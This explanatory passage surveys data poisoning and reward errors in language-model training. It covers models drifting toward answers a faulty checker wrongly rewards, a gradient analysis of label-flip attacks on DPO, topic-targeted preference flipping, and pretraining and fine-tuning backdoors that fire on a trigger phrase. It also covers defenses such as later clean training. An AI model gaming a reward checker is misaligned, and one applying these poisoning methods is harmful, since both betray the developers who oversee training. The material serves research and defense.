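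The last two rows of the table show a danger that doesn't arise in ordinary supervised learning, where the training set is fixed and wrong labels stay on the same examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions, so training can steer it toward whatever the checker wrongly accepts. For example, a checker that accepts any answer containing the word "python" makes few mistakes while the model seldom uses the word. But once a few such answers earn rewards, the model writes more of them, and the checker is soon wrong about nearly every answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts such outcomes well.

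This can happen without an attacker. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the checker was a second language model that tended to accept generic openings. After training, 94% of the answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

Some systematic errors don't have this effect. A trigger that earned a false reward only half the time didn't become dominant, because it gave too small an advantage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that programming tests that passed certain incorrect programs inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems.

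### Reversed preferences

Developers use preference pairs in two main ways. They can train a reward model to score replies and then use its scores as rewards, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Or they can train the language model on the pairs directly, which is called direct preference optimization (DPO). For one pair, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(oβm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

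Here o is +1 if the first reply is recorded as the person's choice and −1 if the second is. m is how much training has increased the model's log-probability for the first reply relative to the second, and β is a fixed scale.

Let q = σ(βm) be the model's estimate of the probability that the person chose the first reply. If the label is "first", training pushes βm up with strength 1 − q. If the label is reversed, training pushes βm down with strength q. These strengths add up to 1, so reversing the label changes the push by 1 whatever the model predicts.

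*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses this fact to analyze attacks on a simplified language model, in which fixed features of each reply determine its probability. Reversing a pair shifts the gradient by a fixed vector,

β × (features of the chosen reply − features of the rejected reply).

An attacker who knows the features can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training starts, whereas the attacker in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiments had to see the model's gradients at every step.

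The formula also shows why random flips do less damage than deliberately chosen ones. At the start of training, m is 0 and q is 1/2 for every pair. Reversing a random fraction p of the pairs then multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 2p, which weakens it without changing its direction. An attacker who reverses pairs whose vectors point the same way can turn the gradient toward a chosen goal.

One way to do this is to reverse preference pairs on a single topic. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes such an attack on a reward model, which then gives inaccurate scores to replies about that topic. If the topic is small, reversing a few pairs is enough to change what the model learns about it, as with clusters of images.

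These calculations explain how chosen flips can do more damage than random ones, but not how much more damage they do in a full-sized model. The features of such a model change during training, so the effect of a flip is not a fixed vector. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also bases its analysis on a simplified model, and includes tests in which the defender misjudges the flip budget.

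### The near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a model during pretraining took about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the size of the model and its dataset. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports the most extensive test of such poisoning up to that time, with models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters trained from scratch. The attack adds new text to the training data rather than flipping labels.

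Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The team wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They added 100, 250 or 500 such documents and trained every configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the data, it would have taken about 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest.

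Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when they included a trigger, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted the attack's success rate with the formula

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵇ),

where n is the number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is no guide to much larger datasets.

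These results suggest that a large amount of clean data will not necessarily dilute an attack. In the dilution experiments with digits, correct and random labels were attached to the same kinds of images, so adding correct labels strengthened the right answer. Ordinary text almost never contains the attacker's trigger, so adding more of it gives the model almost no examples of anything else to write after the trigger. The attacker's documents remain the majority of those containing the trigger, no matter how much other text there is.

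Clean data can still weaken an attack if it comes after the poisoned data. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning of fine-tuning, later training on clean examples eventually reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Further pretraining on clean text also weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but slowly.

Examples that directly contradict the unwanted behavior worked faster. Souly and colleagues planted the same German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, then trained the model on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, and the defender didn't need to know the trigger. It is less clear how well this would work on other backdoors, because earlier research found that some survive such training, particularly in larger models.

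The near-constant count doesn't necessarily apply to a label flipper, who can't add a trigger to the inputs. If the flipper targets an existing topic, a larger dataset from the same source also contains more correct labels on that topic. Under the majority rule, overturning a topic that makes up 1% of the data takes 51 flips among 10,000 preference pairs and 5,001 among a million, so the number of flips needed rises with the dataset's size, but their share of the data doesn't. A label-only backdoor such as FLIP doesn't depend on a local majority, and Souly's experiments don't show how the number of flips it needs would grow with the dataset.
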